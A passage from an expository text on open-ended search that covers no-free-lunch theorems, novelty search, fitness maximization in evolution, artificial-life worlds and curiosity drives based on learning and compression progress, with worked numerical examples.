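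## No-free-lunch theorems and the need for bias

An encoding that makes some candidates easier to reach than others gives a search a bias. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, imply that a search must have some bias to do better than guessing. A critic can use them to argue that open-ended search has an objective, but also needs a separate argument that a bias is a target.

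### The theorem and its smallest case

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) prove that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible problem. A problem here is a function that assigns a score to each candidate. On this average, hill climbing, which moves toward higher scores, is no better at finding high scores than hill descending, which moves toward lower ones, and neither beats testing candidates at random.

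In symbols, for any two algorithms a and b and any number of tests m,

Σ P(s | f, m, a) = Σ P(s | f, m, b)

Both sums run over all possible functions f. P(s | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a, run on f, gets the sequence of scores s in its first m tests. If the algorithm makes no random choices, this probability is 0 or 1, and its sum counts the functions that produce s.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

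- The candidates and the possible scores are finite in number, as they are on any computer.
- Only distinct candidates count as tests. Many evolutionary algorithms test the same candidate more than once, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that such repeats break the theorem's conditions.
- Performance depends only on the scores that the algorithm has seen, not on running time or on untested candidates.
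- Every function counts equally in the average.

The smallest interesting case has three candidates, A, B and C, each either good or bad, which gives eight possible functions. The table shows when each of two fixed search orders first finds a good candidate.

| Good candidates | Order A, B, C | Order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | never |
| A | step 1 | step 3 |
| B | step 2 | step 2 |
| C | step 3 | step 1 |
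| A and B | step 1 | step 2 |
| A and C | step 1 | step 1 |
| B and C | step 2 | step 1 |
| All | step 1 | step 1 |

Every order of testing A, B and C finds a good one at step one for four of the eight functions, at step two for two, at step three for one, and never for one. An algorithm that uses earlier results to choose its next test does no better. If it tests A and A is bad, four functions are still possible. B is good in two of them and C is good in two, so the result gives no reason to test either one first.

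Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives a general formula for the waiting time. If n of N candidates are good, finding the first good one takes (N + 1)/(n + 1) tests on average. With three candidates, that is 2 tests when one is good, 4/3 when two are good and 1 when all are, which agrees with the table.

### What the theorem means for novelty search

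The theorem applies to novelty search, even though novelty search ignores the score for closeness to the exit, because the proof does not require f to measure quality. f can instead assign to each network the place where its robot stops. Novelty search, objective-based search and random search are then three rules for choosing the next network, given the networks and stopping places seen so far. Averaged over every possible assignment of stopping places to networks, all three take equally long to reach the exit.

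The changing novelty score does not avoid the no-free-lunch theorems either, because in this description it is part of the algorithm and f stays fixed. Wolpert and Macready also prove a version for functions that change during the search, averaged over all the ways they could change.

So novelty search's 39 successes in 40 runs must come from a good match between the algorithm and the maze. Lehman and Stanley attribute the success partly to many networks producing the same behavior, which leaves far fewer behaviors than networks to explore. The theorem shows that this is not enough. Suppose that, of 1,000 networks, 900 leave the robot spinning at the start, 99 take it elsewhere and one takes it to the exit. If every way of assigning these outcomes to the networks is equally likely, any search needs (1,000 + 1)/(1 + 1), or about 500, tests on average to find the exit.

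Novelty search has an advantage only if networks similar to one that stops in an unusual place also tend to stop in unusual places. If they do, breeding from that network avoids most of the 900 networks that spin. The even sampling of behaviors that *Novelty search* describes depends on the same condition, and whether it holds depends on both the encoding and the maze.

Lehman and Stanley also defend the simple-to-complex order that NEAT gives their search, which they consider generally beneficial because of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. This order may well help with mazes and walking, but that is an assumption about the problems. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, makes the same point about attempts to refute the theorems by giving shorter programs more weight. People who argue this way assume that simple functions are more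 likely, then show that some algorithms do better if so.

The theorem also limits Lehman and Stanley's claim that novelty search is "immune to the problems of deception". The claim is true in that the novelty score contains no guess about where the exit is, so no such guess can mislead it. But any rule that exploits structure will fail on some landscapes, according to *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017), and only random search avoids this. The maze without outer walls was such a landscape for novelty search. Lehman and Stanley also say that the method is no panacea.

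### Why real problems favor some searches

Giving every function equal weight is the theorem's least realistic assumption, since most functions are pure noise. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley later sharpened the theorem to cover narrower sets of functions. When the functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally on it if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always gives a function in the set.

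The three functions with exactly one good candidate form a closed set, and every search order takes two tests on average. If we remove the function in which only C is good, the set is no longer closed. The order A, B, C then takes 1.5 tests on average, and the order C, B, A takes 2.5.

Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, give two reasons to think that real problems do not form a closed set. The first is that closed sets are extremely rare. With our three candidates, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed. With eight candidates, each good or bad, their formula gives 511 closed sets out of about 10⁷⁷, or roughly 4 in 10⁷⁵. (The paper gives a figure below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for this case, which does not follow from its formula.) This argument is weak on its own, because real problems are not a random draw from all possible sets. Igel and Toussaint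 recognize this and ask whether the rare closed sets might be the ones that matter.

Their other reason is more convincing. In most real problems, some candidates are neighbors, for instance because one mutation turns one into the other, and neighbors' scores rarely differ by the largest possible amount. A set of functions in which they never do cannot be closed under reshuffling, because some reshuffling of the scores would make the best and worst candidates neighbors. Limiting the number of local optima also prevents closure. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, searching near good candidates beats blind search when neighbors have similar scores.

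However, a set that isn't closed only makes an advantage possible, which Igel and Toussaint call a "free appetizer". Knowing that the set isn't closed is not enough to identify which algorithm has the advantage. Wolpert expresses an algorithm's performance as a sum of its results on all functions, each weighted by the probability of meeting that function. Suppose exactly one of our three candidates is good, with probability 0.7 that it is A, 0.2 that it is B and 0.1 that it is C. The order A, B, C then needs 1.4 tests on average, and the order C, B, A needs 2.6. If A and C swap probabilities, the results swap too. Someone who knows only that the probabilities are unequal has no reason to prefer either order.

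Open-ended search also has to suit the problems it is applied to. Real problems have structure, but that does not show that novelty search suits them, and neither does its lack of an objective. Its supporters have to show that it works in each domain, as Lehman and Stanley did with mazes and walkers.

### The exception for champions

Some algorithms are better than others on average over all functions if the problem involves several players and a final contest. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready analyze self-play, in which players train against one another to produce a champion that then meets an opponent. They grade the champion by its worst payoff against any reply, including replies that never came up in training. This breaks the no-free-lunch theorems' assumption that performance depends only on the scores already seen.

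In their smallest example, the player has two strategies, the opponent has two replies, and every payoff is ½ or 1, so there are 16 possible payoff functions. Suppose training tries each strategy once, against the second reply, and the first strategy earns ½ and the second earns 1. Four functions fit these results. The first strategy's worst payoff is ½ in all four. The second's is ½ in two of them and 1 in the other two, or ¾ on average. A rule that picks the second strategy therefore does better on average than one that picks the first, without any assumption about which function is real. A better method can still lose on particular functions.

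This exception doesn't help a search without an objective, because it requires a champion and a standard for grading it. Wolpert and Macready conclude that the original theorem still applies to biological coevolution, which produces no champion for a final test, as long as the same situation never recurs. Brant and Stanley's coevolving mazes and networks are closer to the biological case. If someone took a network from their run and graded it on the hardest maze it might meet, the exception could apply.

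### From bias to objective

A search can have a bias, which determines what it tries first, without having an objective, which determines what counts as success. Wolpert and Macready treat the two separately in their mathematics, where an algorithm chooses candidates and a performance measure grades the results. The order A, B, C is a complete search algorithm with a bias toward A, but it cannot distinguish good candidates from bad ones. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would leave the order unchanged but send a hill climber in the opposite direction.

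So search without any objective is coherent, since an algorithm needs only a rule for what to try next. But judging one search better than another requires an objective. In the maze experiments, objective-based search used distance to the exit to decide which robots bred, while novelty search ignored that distance. A run of either method counted as a success if a robot reached the exit. Removing this test would not change how the robots drove, but without it nobody could report 39 successes in 40 runs.

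Anyone who says an open-ended search has produced worthwhile things needs a standard too. But they can apply it after the run, so it does not steer the search, and different people can apply different standards to the same run.

A score that decides which candidates breed can be both a bias and an objective. The score f = b − d is a bias when the program uses it to choose parents, because it amounts to a guess about where to look next. It is also an objective, because it measures what the experimenter wants. Novelty is a bias too when it is used to choose parents, but it is an objective only if the experimenter wants variety for its own sake rather than a robot at the exit.

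Tuning can also turn a bias into an objective. Suppose an experimenter wants candidate A, tries all six possible search orders, and keeps one that finds A first. The order is again A, B, C, but now A comes first because the experimenter wanted it. We can't tell this from the order alone. We would have to know how the experimenter chose it and whether they would have chosen a different one if they had wanted C.

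Novelty search involves some tuning of this kind. Lehman and Stanley describe k, the number of neighbors in the novelty score, as "determined experimentally", and Gomes and colleagues compared six values of k by how often the search reached the exit. But choosing one of six settings can convey at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information about the goal, and specifying one square out of 16 takes 4 bits, so a value of k chosen this way cannot encode the location of the exit. An experimenter who adjusts the encoding, the sensors and the behavior measure over hundreds of runs can put much more information about the goal into the search.

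Moving the exit, which helped to judge end position as a behavior measure, is also a good test of tuning. If the tuned search works only for the original exit, its bias is directing it toward that exit, as an objective would.

A bias can also be so strong that it no longer matters whether we call it a bias or an objective. If a program starts from a stored solution to a maze and makes small changes to it, its designer has decided the outcome, even though no rule rewards reaching the exit. Most encodings have much weaker biases. NEAT's bias toward small networks, for example, does not single out any one behavior.

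### Using an objective to choose the search rule

A defender of objectives can accept all this and use the objective to choose the search method rather than to select robots. If novelty search solves hard mazes more often than objective-based search, anyone who wants a solved maze should choose novelty search for that reason. On this view, Lehman and Stanley's results count only against algorithms that cannot plan. Their objective-based search breeds from whichever robots are currently closest to the exit. A planner with the same goal would explore the maze, because knowing more about it would help.

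This is a fair description of the maze experiments, which compared search rules by how often they reached an exit. It shows that the person choosing the rule has an objective, but not that novelty search has one. The program runs the same way whether someone picked it to solve a maze or out of curiosity.

The argument is harder to apply to ambitious goals, because the chooser needs results to compare. Testing ten search rules with 40 runs each, at up to 250,000 robot trials per run, could take 100 million trials, even for a maze that some rules can solve. If nobody has ever reached the goal, no rule has any successes to compare, and the chooser would have to compare how close the rules came. Lehman and Stanley's objection to such scores would apply again, because deceptive scores could lead to the wrong choice of rule, just as they led to the wrong choice of robots.

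Choosing a method by its past results also requires an assumption. Scientists often use cross-validation, which picks the method that has done best on data held out from its training. Wolpert compares this with anti-cross-validation, which picks the method that has done worst, and proves that neither beats the other over all possible problems. In his example, Professor Smith's search algorithms have usually outperformed Professor Jones's. Without some assumption about the world, that record gives no reason to expect Smith's next algorithm to outperform Jones's.

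Wolpert argues that scientists rely on an assumption nobody has managed to state formally when they choose the search rule that has performed best so far. He doesn't recommend choosing the worst performer instead. The assumption seems safe when the next problem resembles the earlier ones, so a rule that has solved 40 mazes is a sensible choice for a similar maze. It is much less safe when the rule's record comes from modest goals and the next goal is remote.

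## Biological evolution as a test case

Biological evolution is a useful test case because nobody chose natural selection for its past results or tuned it toward a goal. Every system discussed so far had a designer who might have built a target into it without noticing. If evolution also has a hidden objective, perhaps every search needs one. If it has none, the objectives that critics find in artificial systems may come from the designers.

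The obvious candidate for a fixed objective in evolution is fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring an organism leaves or can expect to leave. Fitness in nature is a tally of what happens, whereas the maze score f was an experimenter's guess about which robots were getting closer to the exit. A critic can still argue that evolution maximizes this tally. Paternotte (2020) distinguishes whether natural selection tends to maximize something from whether it produces organisms that act as if they were maximizing something.

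### Fisher, Hamilton and Grafen

In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, a population's mean fitness increases at a rate equal to its additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation predicted by adding up the average effects of single genes. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness should never fall. The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a population climbing hills in a landscape whose height is mean fitness, and took the theorem as support. In this picture, evolution works much like objective-based search in the maze.

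In 1964, William Hamilton extended the measure of fitness to include effects on relatives. An organism's inclusive fitness counts its own offspring plus the extra offspring it helps others raise, each weighted by how closely related they are. Suppose an alarm call reduces the caller's own offspring by one on average and lets three full siblings raise one more each. Full siblings have a weight of ½, so the call changes inclusive fitness by 3 × ½ − 1 = +0.5, although an animal that maximized only its own offspring would not make the call.

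Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, formalizes this idea. He uses an optimization program, a tool from economics that specifies a set of possible strategies and a quantity to maximize, and proves links between its solutions and changes in gene frequencies. Broadly, selection always changes gene frequencies in the direction of greater inclusive fitness. Once no feasible mutation can spread, every organism acts as if it maximized its inclusive fitness.

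Grafen's result assumes that the effects of social behavior are additive and that an organism's fitness does not depend on how common its type is. If the result held without these assumptions, evolution would have an objective that nobody specified.

### Hawks and doves

In the hawk and dove game, a standard model of animal conflict, a strategy's success depends on how common it is. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2. Two doves share it and get 1 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Two hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win the prize or suffer an injury worth −4, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average.

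| Share of hawks | Average for a hawk | Average for a dove | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 percent | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 30 percent | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| 50 percent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 70 percent | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

In a hawk-dove game, a population of only doves has an average payoff of 1. The first hawks get twice that, so hawks spread until they make up half the population, when both types average 0.5. The average payoff falls throughout, even though selection favors the type with the higher payoff at every step.

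Fisher's theorem holds in this example only in a weaker form. As the philosopher Jonathan Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, George Price argued in 1972 that the theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness, the part that would occur if the average effect of each gene stayed the same. Suppose that in the game, offspring inherit their parent's strategy and each animal's number of offspring is one plus its payoff. With 10 percent hawks, hawks average 2.7 offspring and doves 1.9, so the next generation has 13.6 percent hawks. If those averages stayed fixed, mean fitness would rise by 0.029, which is the variance in fitness (0.0576) divided by the mean (1.98), as the theorem requires. But more hawks means more fights, so the mean falls by 0.017.

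One defense is that selection raises fitness in a constant environment, and that the extra fights count as a change in the environment. Birch argues that this defense is empty when fitness depends on who else is present, because selection always changes the mix of types, and therefore the environment. He also cites a model by Patrick Moran in which mean fitness falls even though each genotype's fitness is fixed, because sexual reproduction keeps breaking up good combinations of genes.

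The claim that organisms act as if they maximized fitness holds up better. When half the population are hawks, no animal could gain by switching, so each is doing its best given what the others do. But the best strategy changes with the population, because hawks are fitter than doves when hawks are rare and less fit when they are common. Fitness here, like the novelty score, therefore fails the test of ranking candidates the same way whatever came before.

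A critic could look for some other quantity that selection always raises. According to *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, one can define such a quantity quite generally, but it equals fitness only when the effects of behavior are additive. In the hawk and dove game, one such quantity is the share of hawks times the share of doves, which rises from 0 to a maximum of ¼ when half the population are hawks. We can find it only by first working out which type does better at each mixture. It describes where selection leads but does not guide selection.

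Grafen's result also has a gap that matters more for open-ended search. His optimization program starts from a fixed set of strategies, and his proofs assume no mutations. They concern which available strategy wins, whereas open-ended search is supposed to produce new ones. Even when the strategies are fixed, a population can leave the optimum. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause severe anemia. If everyone carried exactly one copy, everyone would have the best available body, yet with random mating a quarter of the next generation would have two copies and another quarter none. Grafen himself has pointed out cases like this.

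### Rankings across time and across niches

Fitness does sometimes keep climbing. *Open-Ended Evolution*, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues' account of a 2015 workshop, reports that fitness gains in Richard Lenski's long-running laboratory experiment with *E. coli* fit a curve with no upper limit. This is good evidence of hill-climbing, but the environment was simple and stable. Even there, some populations split into types that fed on each other's waste, and each type's success came to depend on how common it was.

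Yeast provides the opposite case. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* (Buskirk, Rokes and Lang, 2020) describes an experiment in which about 600 populations evolved for 1,000 generations. In one population, a cell line from the end of the experiment lost to its own ancestor in direct competition, even though new types had taken over that population several times in between. These cells host a killer virus. Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, take the result as confirmation that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. We can't estimate from one population how often this happens. But if A loses to B, B loses to C and C loses to A, no fixed score can match all three results.

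Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, conclude that a pure optimization approach works only when the feedback between organisms and their environment is particularly simple. If plants compete for one nutrient and affect each other only by using it up, the type that can persist on the least nutrient will exclude the others, whatever order they arrive in. Evolution then has something close to a fixed objective. Once plants also shade, poison or shelter one another, this ranking by nutrient requirement can break down.

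Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use evolution to question how computer scientists think about goals. Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards. Its three "dogmas", as earlier critics called them, are focusing on modeling the environment instead of the agent, treating learning as a search for a best solution, and expressing every goal as one numerical reward. Hamidi and Deacon reply that adaptation involves two processes, one that improves fitness within a way of life and another that keeps producing new ways of life. They argue that no single reward can represent the result, because nothing makes grass better than grasshoppers or the reverse.

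This example counts against a single objective for all of evolution, which is the question here, but it doesn't show a violation of the mathematical requirement they cite. That requirement is that one agent can compare any two outcomes. Grass and grasshoppers are separate organisms, and each could have a complete ranking of its own outcomes even if no ranking covers both.

Their other argument concerns the goals of a single organism. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death to at most 10 percent. Plan A brings 10 units of food at 20 percent risk, and plan B brings 4 units at 10 percent, so the animal must choose B. If it instead follows its plan only half the time and otherwise hides in perfect safety, plan A brings 5 units at 10 percent risk and plan B brings 2 units at 5 percent, so it should choose A. An animal maximizing an average reward would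 never switch in this way, because hiding half the time would halve the advantage of the better plan without changing which plan is better. The argument is sound for an animal with a strict limit on risk. But selection might instead produce animals that trade food against risk according to expected offspring, and a single number could represent that trade-off.

### Rising complexity

Evolution could lack a fixed score and still have a direction. The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than the first cells, and biologists disagree about why. The trend is driven if something pushes lineages toward greater complexity. It is passive if lineages are as likely to lose complexity as to gain it, and the maximum rises only because complexity cannot fall below some minimum.

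Lehman and Stanley draw on the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that the trend toward greater complexity is passive. Life began near the minimum complexity a cell needs to reproduce, so it could spread only toward greater complexity. In a simple model, 16 lineages start at level 1, the minimum. At each step, a lineage moves up or down one level with equal probability, except that a lineage at level 1 stays there instead of moving down. After four steps, on average, six lineages are at level 1, four each are at levels 2 and 3, and one each is at levels 4 and 5. The average level has risen from 1 to about 2.2, although no rule favors complexity.

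If every lineage were pushed toward greater complexity, the simplest organisms should have become more complex too. Bacteria remain simple and abundant, which fits the passive account. But selection could still push some lineages toward complexity while bacteria stay in niches that suit simple organisms.

Lehman and Stanley also cite Daniel McShea among the biologists who doubt that selection always explains the increase in complexity. Michael Lynch goes further and argues that biologists neglect other processes, such as random genetic drift. On this view, as in the stepping-stone argument, strong selection can even hold complexity back, because it eliminates the slightly harmful intermediate steps that some innovations require.

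Others give selection a larger role. At the workshop that Taylor and colleagues describe, Nathaniel Virgo proposed that open-ended evolution needs landscapes on which fitter organisms also tend to be more complex. In Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs, coevolution led to greater complexity, so selection can raise complexity. But Gould's argument shows that a trend toward complexity can also arise without selection favoring it. We can't tell from the experiment or the argument how much each process contributed to the complexity of life on Earth.

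In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) measured novelty, complexity and adaptation separately in a population of simulated cells that could form groups. They identified ten distinct group shapes over the run, and found that the three measures were only loosely related and sometimes diverged. They picked this population out of 40 for its unusual shape, so it may not be typical. The program also gave cells more resources the larger their group was, up to 12 members, so its designers built in part of the pressure toward group living.

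Lehman and Stanley's own experiments suggest that complexity is a poor measure of progress. The best walkers from novelty search walked farther than those from objective-based search, but their networks were simpler, with about 88 connections on average against 273. Lehman and Stanley take this as a sign that novelty search climbs the ladder of complexity more efficiently.

### Nature as a passive novelty search

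Lehman and Stanley describe natural evolution, in part, as a passive novelty search under a minimal criterion, the pass-or-fail condition discussed earlier. An organism meets this criterion by surviving long enough to reproduce. An unusual new organism that does so can persist, and it may do better if it finds a way of life without competitors. Sometimes being rare is itself an advantage, as when animals prefer mates with unusual traits. Selection then favors difference directly, as novelty search does. They summarize evolution as a process that finds many ways to accomplish one task, reproduction.

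They concede there is no evidence that evolution explicitly searches for novelty. They also acknowledge that by open-ended evolution they mean only the continued production of new forms, while artificial life researchers usually mean the continued production of adaptive traits.

The description explains why grass and grasshoppers can coexist, but it leaves out competition among organisms that live the same way. In Lenski's flasks, bacteria that already met the criterion kept losing to bacteria that reproduced faster. Nature is closer to MAP-Elites, which ranks candidates only against others in the same cell, but in nature no one defines the cells, and organisms create new ones as they evolve.

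### Worlds where survival is the only test

Artificial life researchers have tried to reproduce the open-endedness of biological evolution by building worlds without an explicit fitness function. In Tierra, Thomas Ray's world of self-copying programs, parasites evolved, followed by programs that were immune to them. But according to Taylor and colleagues, every run eventually reached a state in which new variants appeared but made no difference to survival, so removing the explicit fitness function was not enough to keep evolution going in Tierra.

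Geb, built by Alastair Channon, also has no fitness function. Its agents have evolving neural networks and succeed or fail through their interactions with one another. They evolved to follow, fight, flee from and mimic other agents. Geb was the first artificial system to pass a statistical test for unbounded evolution, based on how long new components persist. The fossil record also passes this test. However, Channon acknowledges that it becomes harder to see what the agents have evolved to do as a run goes on.

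In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) gradually removed the external fitness function during 12 runs of 10,000 generations to test the effect of its absence. Seven runs remained active, meaning that at least a tenth of changes to the genome typically lasted more than 500 generations. With so few runs, the true proportion that would remain active could be anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent. Lasting changes may also have no effect on how an organism lives. Sharma's measure of the organisms' complexity leveled off in all seven active runs.

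"Complete" removal of fitness is also too strong a description of what she did. Three mechanisms replaced the fitness function:

- Organisms pay a metabolic cost that grows with genome length to the power 1.5, so a genome four times as long costs eight times as much. Among those that can pay, the program selects by comparing energy efficiency, resource gathering and stability in interactions.
- A regulator adjusts how harsh the world is, to keep 70 to 90 percent of the population viable. (The formula as printed makes the world harsher when too few survive, which is presumably a slip.)
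- An archive stores unusual genomes and puts them back into the population when novelty runs low.

The program never adds these into one score, but a designer chose them all, and the three traits in the first work much like several objectives at once. Survival alone did not keep Genesis going, since the failure rate rose from 42 percent to more than 90 percent without either the regulator or the archive.

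In a later experiment, Sharma let organisms change their surroundings by releasing a lasting chemical. In half of the 20 runs, the release carried the same penalty but produced no chemical, so she could separate the chemical's effect from the penalty's. The chemical made no difference, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because measured complexity was zero in both groups and the organisms' behavior never responded to the chemical.

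### Physics and chemistry as the designer's domain

A critic can object that nature also has a fixed domain. Lehman and Stanley credit the maze walls and the walker's body with keeping novelty search productive, and physics and chemistry may play the same role in evolution. Virgo's view at the workshop supports this, since he called open-endedness a property of the fitness landscape, not of the evolutionary process. If so, much of evolution's inventiveness would come from the world in which it occurs.

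Physics is fixed in advance and limits what evolution can produce. As David Ackley and Guillaume Beslon argued at the workshop, the limit Banzhaf and colleagues describe for levels of organization also applies to the major transitions in evolution, in which separate organisms combine into larger ones, as single cells did to form animals.

But physics does not reward organisms for reaching a particular result. Changing the strength of gravity would change which animals do best, just as it would reorder the walkers in POET's simulator. POET also has a separate rule that rewards moving forward, which nature lacks. Hamidi and Deacon trace the goals of organisms back to thermodynamics, since a living thing must keep rebuilding itself to avoid reaching equilibrium with its surroundings. This condition for staying in the search resembles a minimal criterion, and there are countless ways to meet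 it.

Real matter also offers more to discover than a simulator does, as the evolved circuit that worked as a radio showed. Researchers do not know how to build in that richness on purpose. Steen Rasmussen, who works on artificial cells, warned at the workshop that adding complexity carelessly would probably yield only "black tar". We also cannot tell from Earth how readily physics produces endless novelty, because Earth is only one case, and we know about it only because it produced us.

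Sharma suspects that fixed physics stopped Genesis, and she plans to let the physics evolve. A hundred worlds will differ in how quickly chemicals spread and decay and how much energy enters, and worlds will reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain. Someone therefore has to decide before the run how to measure complexity, and that measure will determine the fitness of worlds instead of organisms.

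## Learning progress and compression progress as general drives

Several researchers have proposed that an agent should seek out whatever it is currently getting better at. Unlike Sharma's plan for evolving worlds, this drive does not require anyone to choose in advance which properties count. It refers only to the agent's own improvement, so in principle it could guide a robot, a video game player or a mathematician. Critics could not point to a hand-made list of measurements as the hidden objective, so the main candidate would be the drive itself.

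### From surprise to improvement

Early versions of artificial curiosity rewarded surprise. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent with a model that predicted its next sensory inputs, and rewarded the agent in proportion to the model's errors. This reward sends the agent to places where its model is poor, which helps if the model can improve there. But nobody can predict the static on a detuned television, so the agent can keep collecting reward by watching it indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

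Suppose an agent can watch either coin flips or a pattern of lights. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every flip. The error on the lights falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and then to 0.20 as the agent learns the pattern. An agent rewarded for error will then switch to the coin, because the coin's error is now higher. If the reward is the drop in error instead, the agent gets 0.10 at each step from the lights and nothing from the coin, so it stays with the lights. Schmidhuber made this change, from rewarding error to rewarding its reduction, in 1991.

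Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, give a robot a drive to maximize its learning progress, which they define as the recent fall in its prediction errors. Their program divides the robot's situations into regions and keeps a separate predictor and list of errors for each, so that switching activities doesn't count as progress. Without regions, a robot whose average error is 0.8 when it grips objects and 0.2 when it turns its head would appear to improve by 0.6 when it switched from gripping to head-turning. Practice at gripping would rarely reduce its error that much, so the robot would keep switching. Progress in a region is its average error about 15 experiences ago minus its average error now, and each average covers roughly 25 experiences. The robot usually picks the action whose region has shown the most progress, and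 sometimes acts at random.

Oudeyer and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that had to predict its distance from a toy that responded to the pitch of the robot's sounds. One range of pitches made the toy move at random. Another made it jump to the robot, which is easy to predict, and a third made it stop, so that the distance depended on how the robot drove. After about 250 exploratory actions, the robot concentrated on the easy range and then moved on to the third, rarely using the random one. Over 100 runs, it learned the third range about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random. The researchers scored both robots only on the third range, which they knew was worth learning, but the robots did not have this information.

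They also put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite or bash. They built a simulation from recordings of the robot's actions and ran it 200 times. In every run the robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the biteable toy, and in 78 percent it went through a similar period of bashing. Nobody had programmed either skill as a goal. But the robot had only three sensors, which detected an object in view, something in its mouth, and something swinging in front of it. Biting and bashing were among the few ways to change those readings, so the designers had already narrowed the range of skills that the drive could lead to.

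Whether a drive for progress escapes the noisy television depends on how the program measures progress. A simple method tests the model on an observation before and after it learns from that observation. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a coin, sees heads and moves to 0.55. Its error on that flip falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, although it has learned nothing about the next flip, and every later flip earns a similar reward. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent with a one-step reward of this kind finished with an average error of 2.94 in a world that contained random regions, worse than the 2.35 of an agent that explored at random. According to the paper, this need not happen in worlds without noise. Oudeyer and colleagues avoid the false reward by recording each error before the robot learns from that experience. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also proposes monitoring learning progress as the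 remedy, but still calls robust exploration near such distractions an open problem.

### A fast average and a slow one

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to success at tasks instead of errors in prediction. Its agent plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools, and each task is to obtain one of 107 items. For every task, the program keeps a running average of recent success and a second, slower average. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the two, so the agent also goes back to practicing tasks it is forgetting.

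Before taking the gap, the program passes each average p through a reweighting formula, which with their settings simplifies to

f(p) = 0.9p / (0.8p + 0.1)

This stretches differences between low success rates and shrinks differences between high ones. With invented success rates, it gives:

| Task | Slow average | Fast average | Plain gap | Gap after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
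| Impossible so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stuck at 20 percent | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Newly learnable | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Half learned | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Slipping away | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The third row shows a case where this method improves on a fixed window of difficulty like POET's. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in a fifth of its attempts, even a perfect player succeeds only 20 percent of the time. A program that looks for tasks of middling difficulty would keep choosing this one even when the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

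When the program picked tasks at random, the agent learned to obtain 17 items. An item counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 5 percent of the time. A bonus for collecting any item on the list raised the total to 43, and restricting the bonus to items the agent could not yet reliably obtain raised it to about 70. Adding the learning-progress curriculum brought it to 82. These figures come from a single plotted run of each version, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. Kanitscheider and colleagues report that results varied little between runs. The bonuses account for most of the improvement, and they depend directly on the designers' list.

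The reweighting also reflects a judgment about what learning is for. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted an agent that learns many tasks, and they say they care much more about improving from 0.01 to 5 percent on a new task than from 95 to 99.99 percent on an old one. Someone training a surgical robot would probably choose the opposite weights.

### Bits saved

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes a more general drive that needs no list of tasks. The agent stores everything it has observed and keeps trying to compress it, which means finding a shorter description from which a program can reconstruct the data. Any regularity helps. The law of gravity, for example, lets someone record many falling apples with far fewer numbers. Compression progress is the number of bits saved when the agent finds a better description:

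reward = length of past data under the old compressor − length of the same data under the new one

Suppose the agent has recorded 1,000 bits, and its compressor stores them in 700. If it then notices a regularity that reduces the length to 640, it earns a reward of 60, the number of bits saved. It earns nothing if the 1,000 bits are pure noise, because no compressor can shorten them. It also earns nothing if they repeat a pattern it already knows, because their compressed length, perhaps 20 bits, stays the same. In Schmidhuber's examples, an agent that sits in the dark and one that watches white noise are equally bored.

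The reward has to compare the old and new compressors on the same data. If 100 bits of noise arrive while the agent is making its discovery, the new compressor needs 740 bits for the longer record, and comparing that with the earlier 700 would make it seem that compression got worse. The compressed length also has to include the compressor itself. Otherwise an agent could copy the noise into its compressor, store the data in zero bits and receive a reward of 1,000 without learning anything.

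Schmidhuber uses this drive to explain science, art and jokes. A song that someone has just heard ten times can't be compressed any further, and a song in an unfamiliar style may seem too irregular to compress. The songs in between are interesting while the listener is still learning their structure. Schmidhuber's evidence is mostly anecdotes, such as his own grin in the mirror when he was learning to juggle, and he proposes experiments to test whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions improve fastest.

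### The parts that do not change

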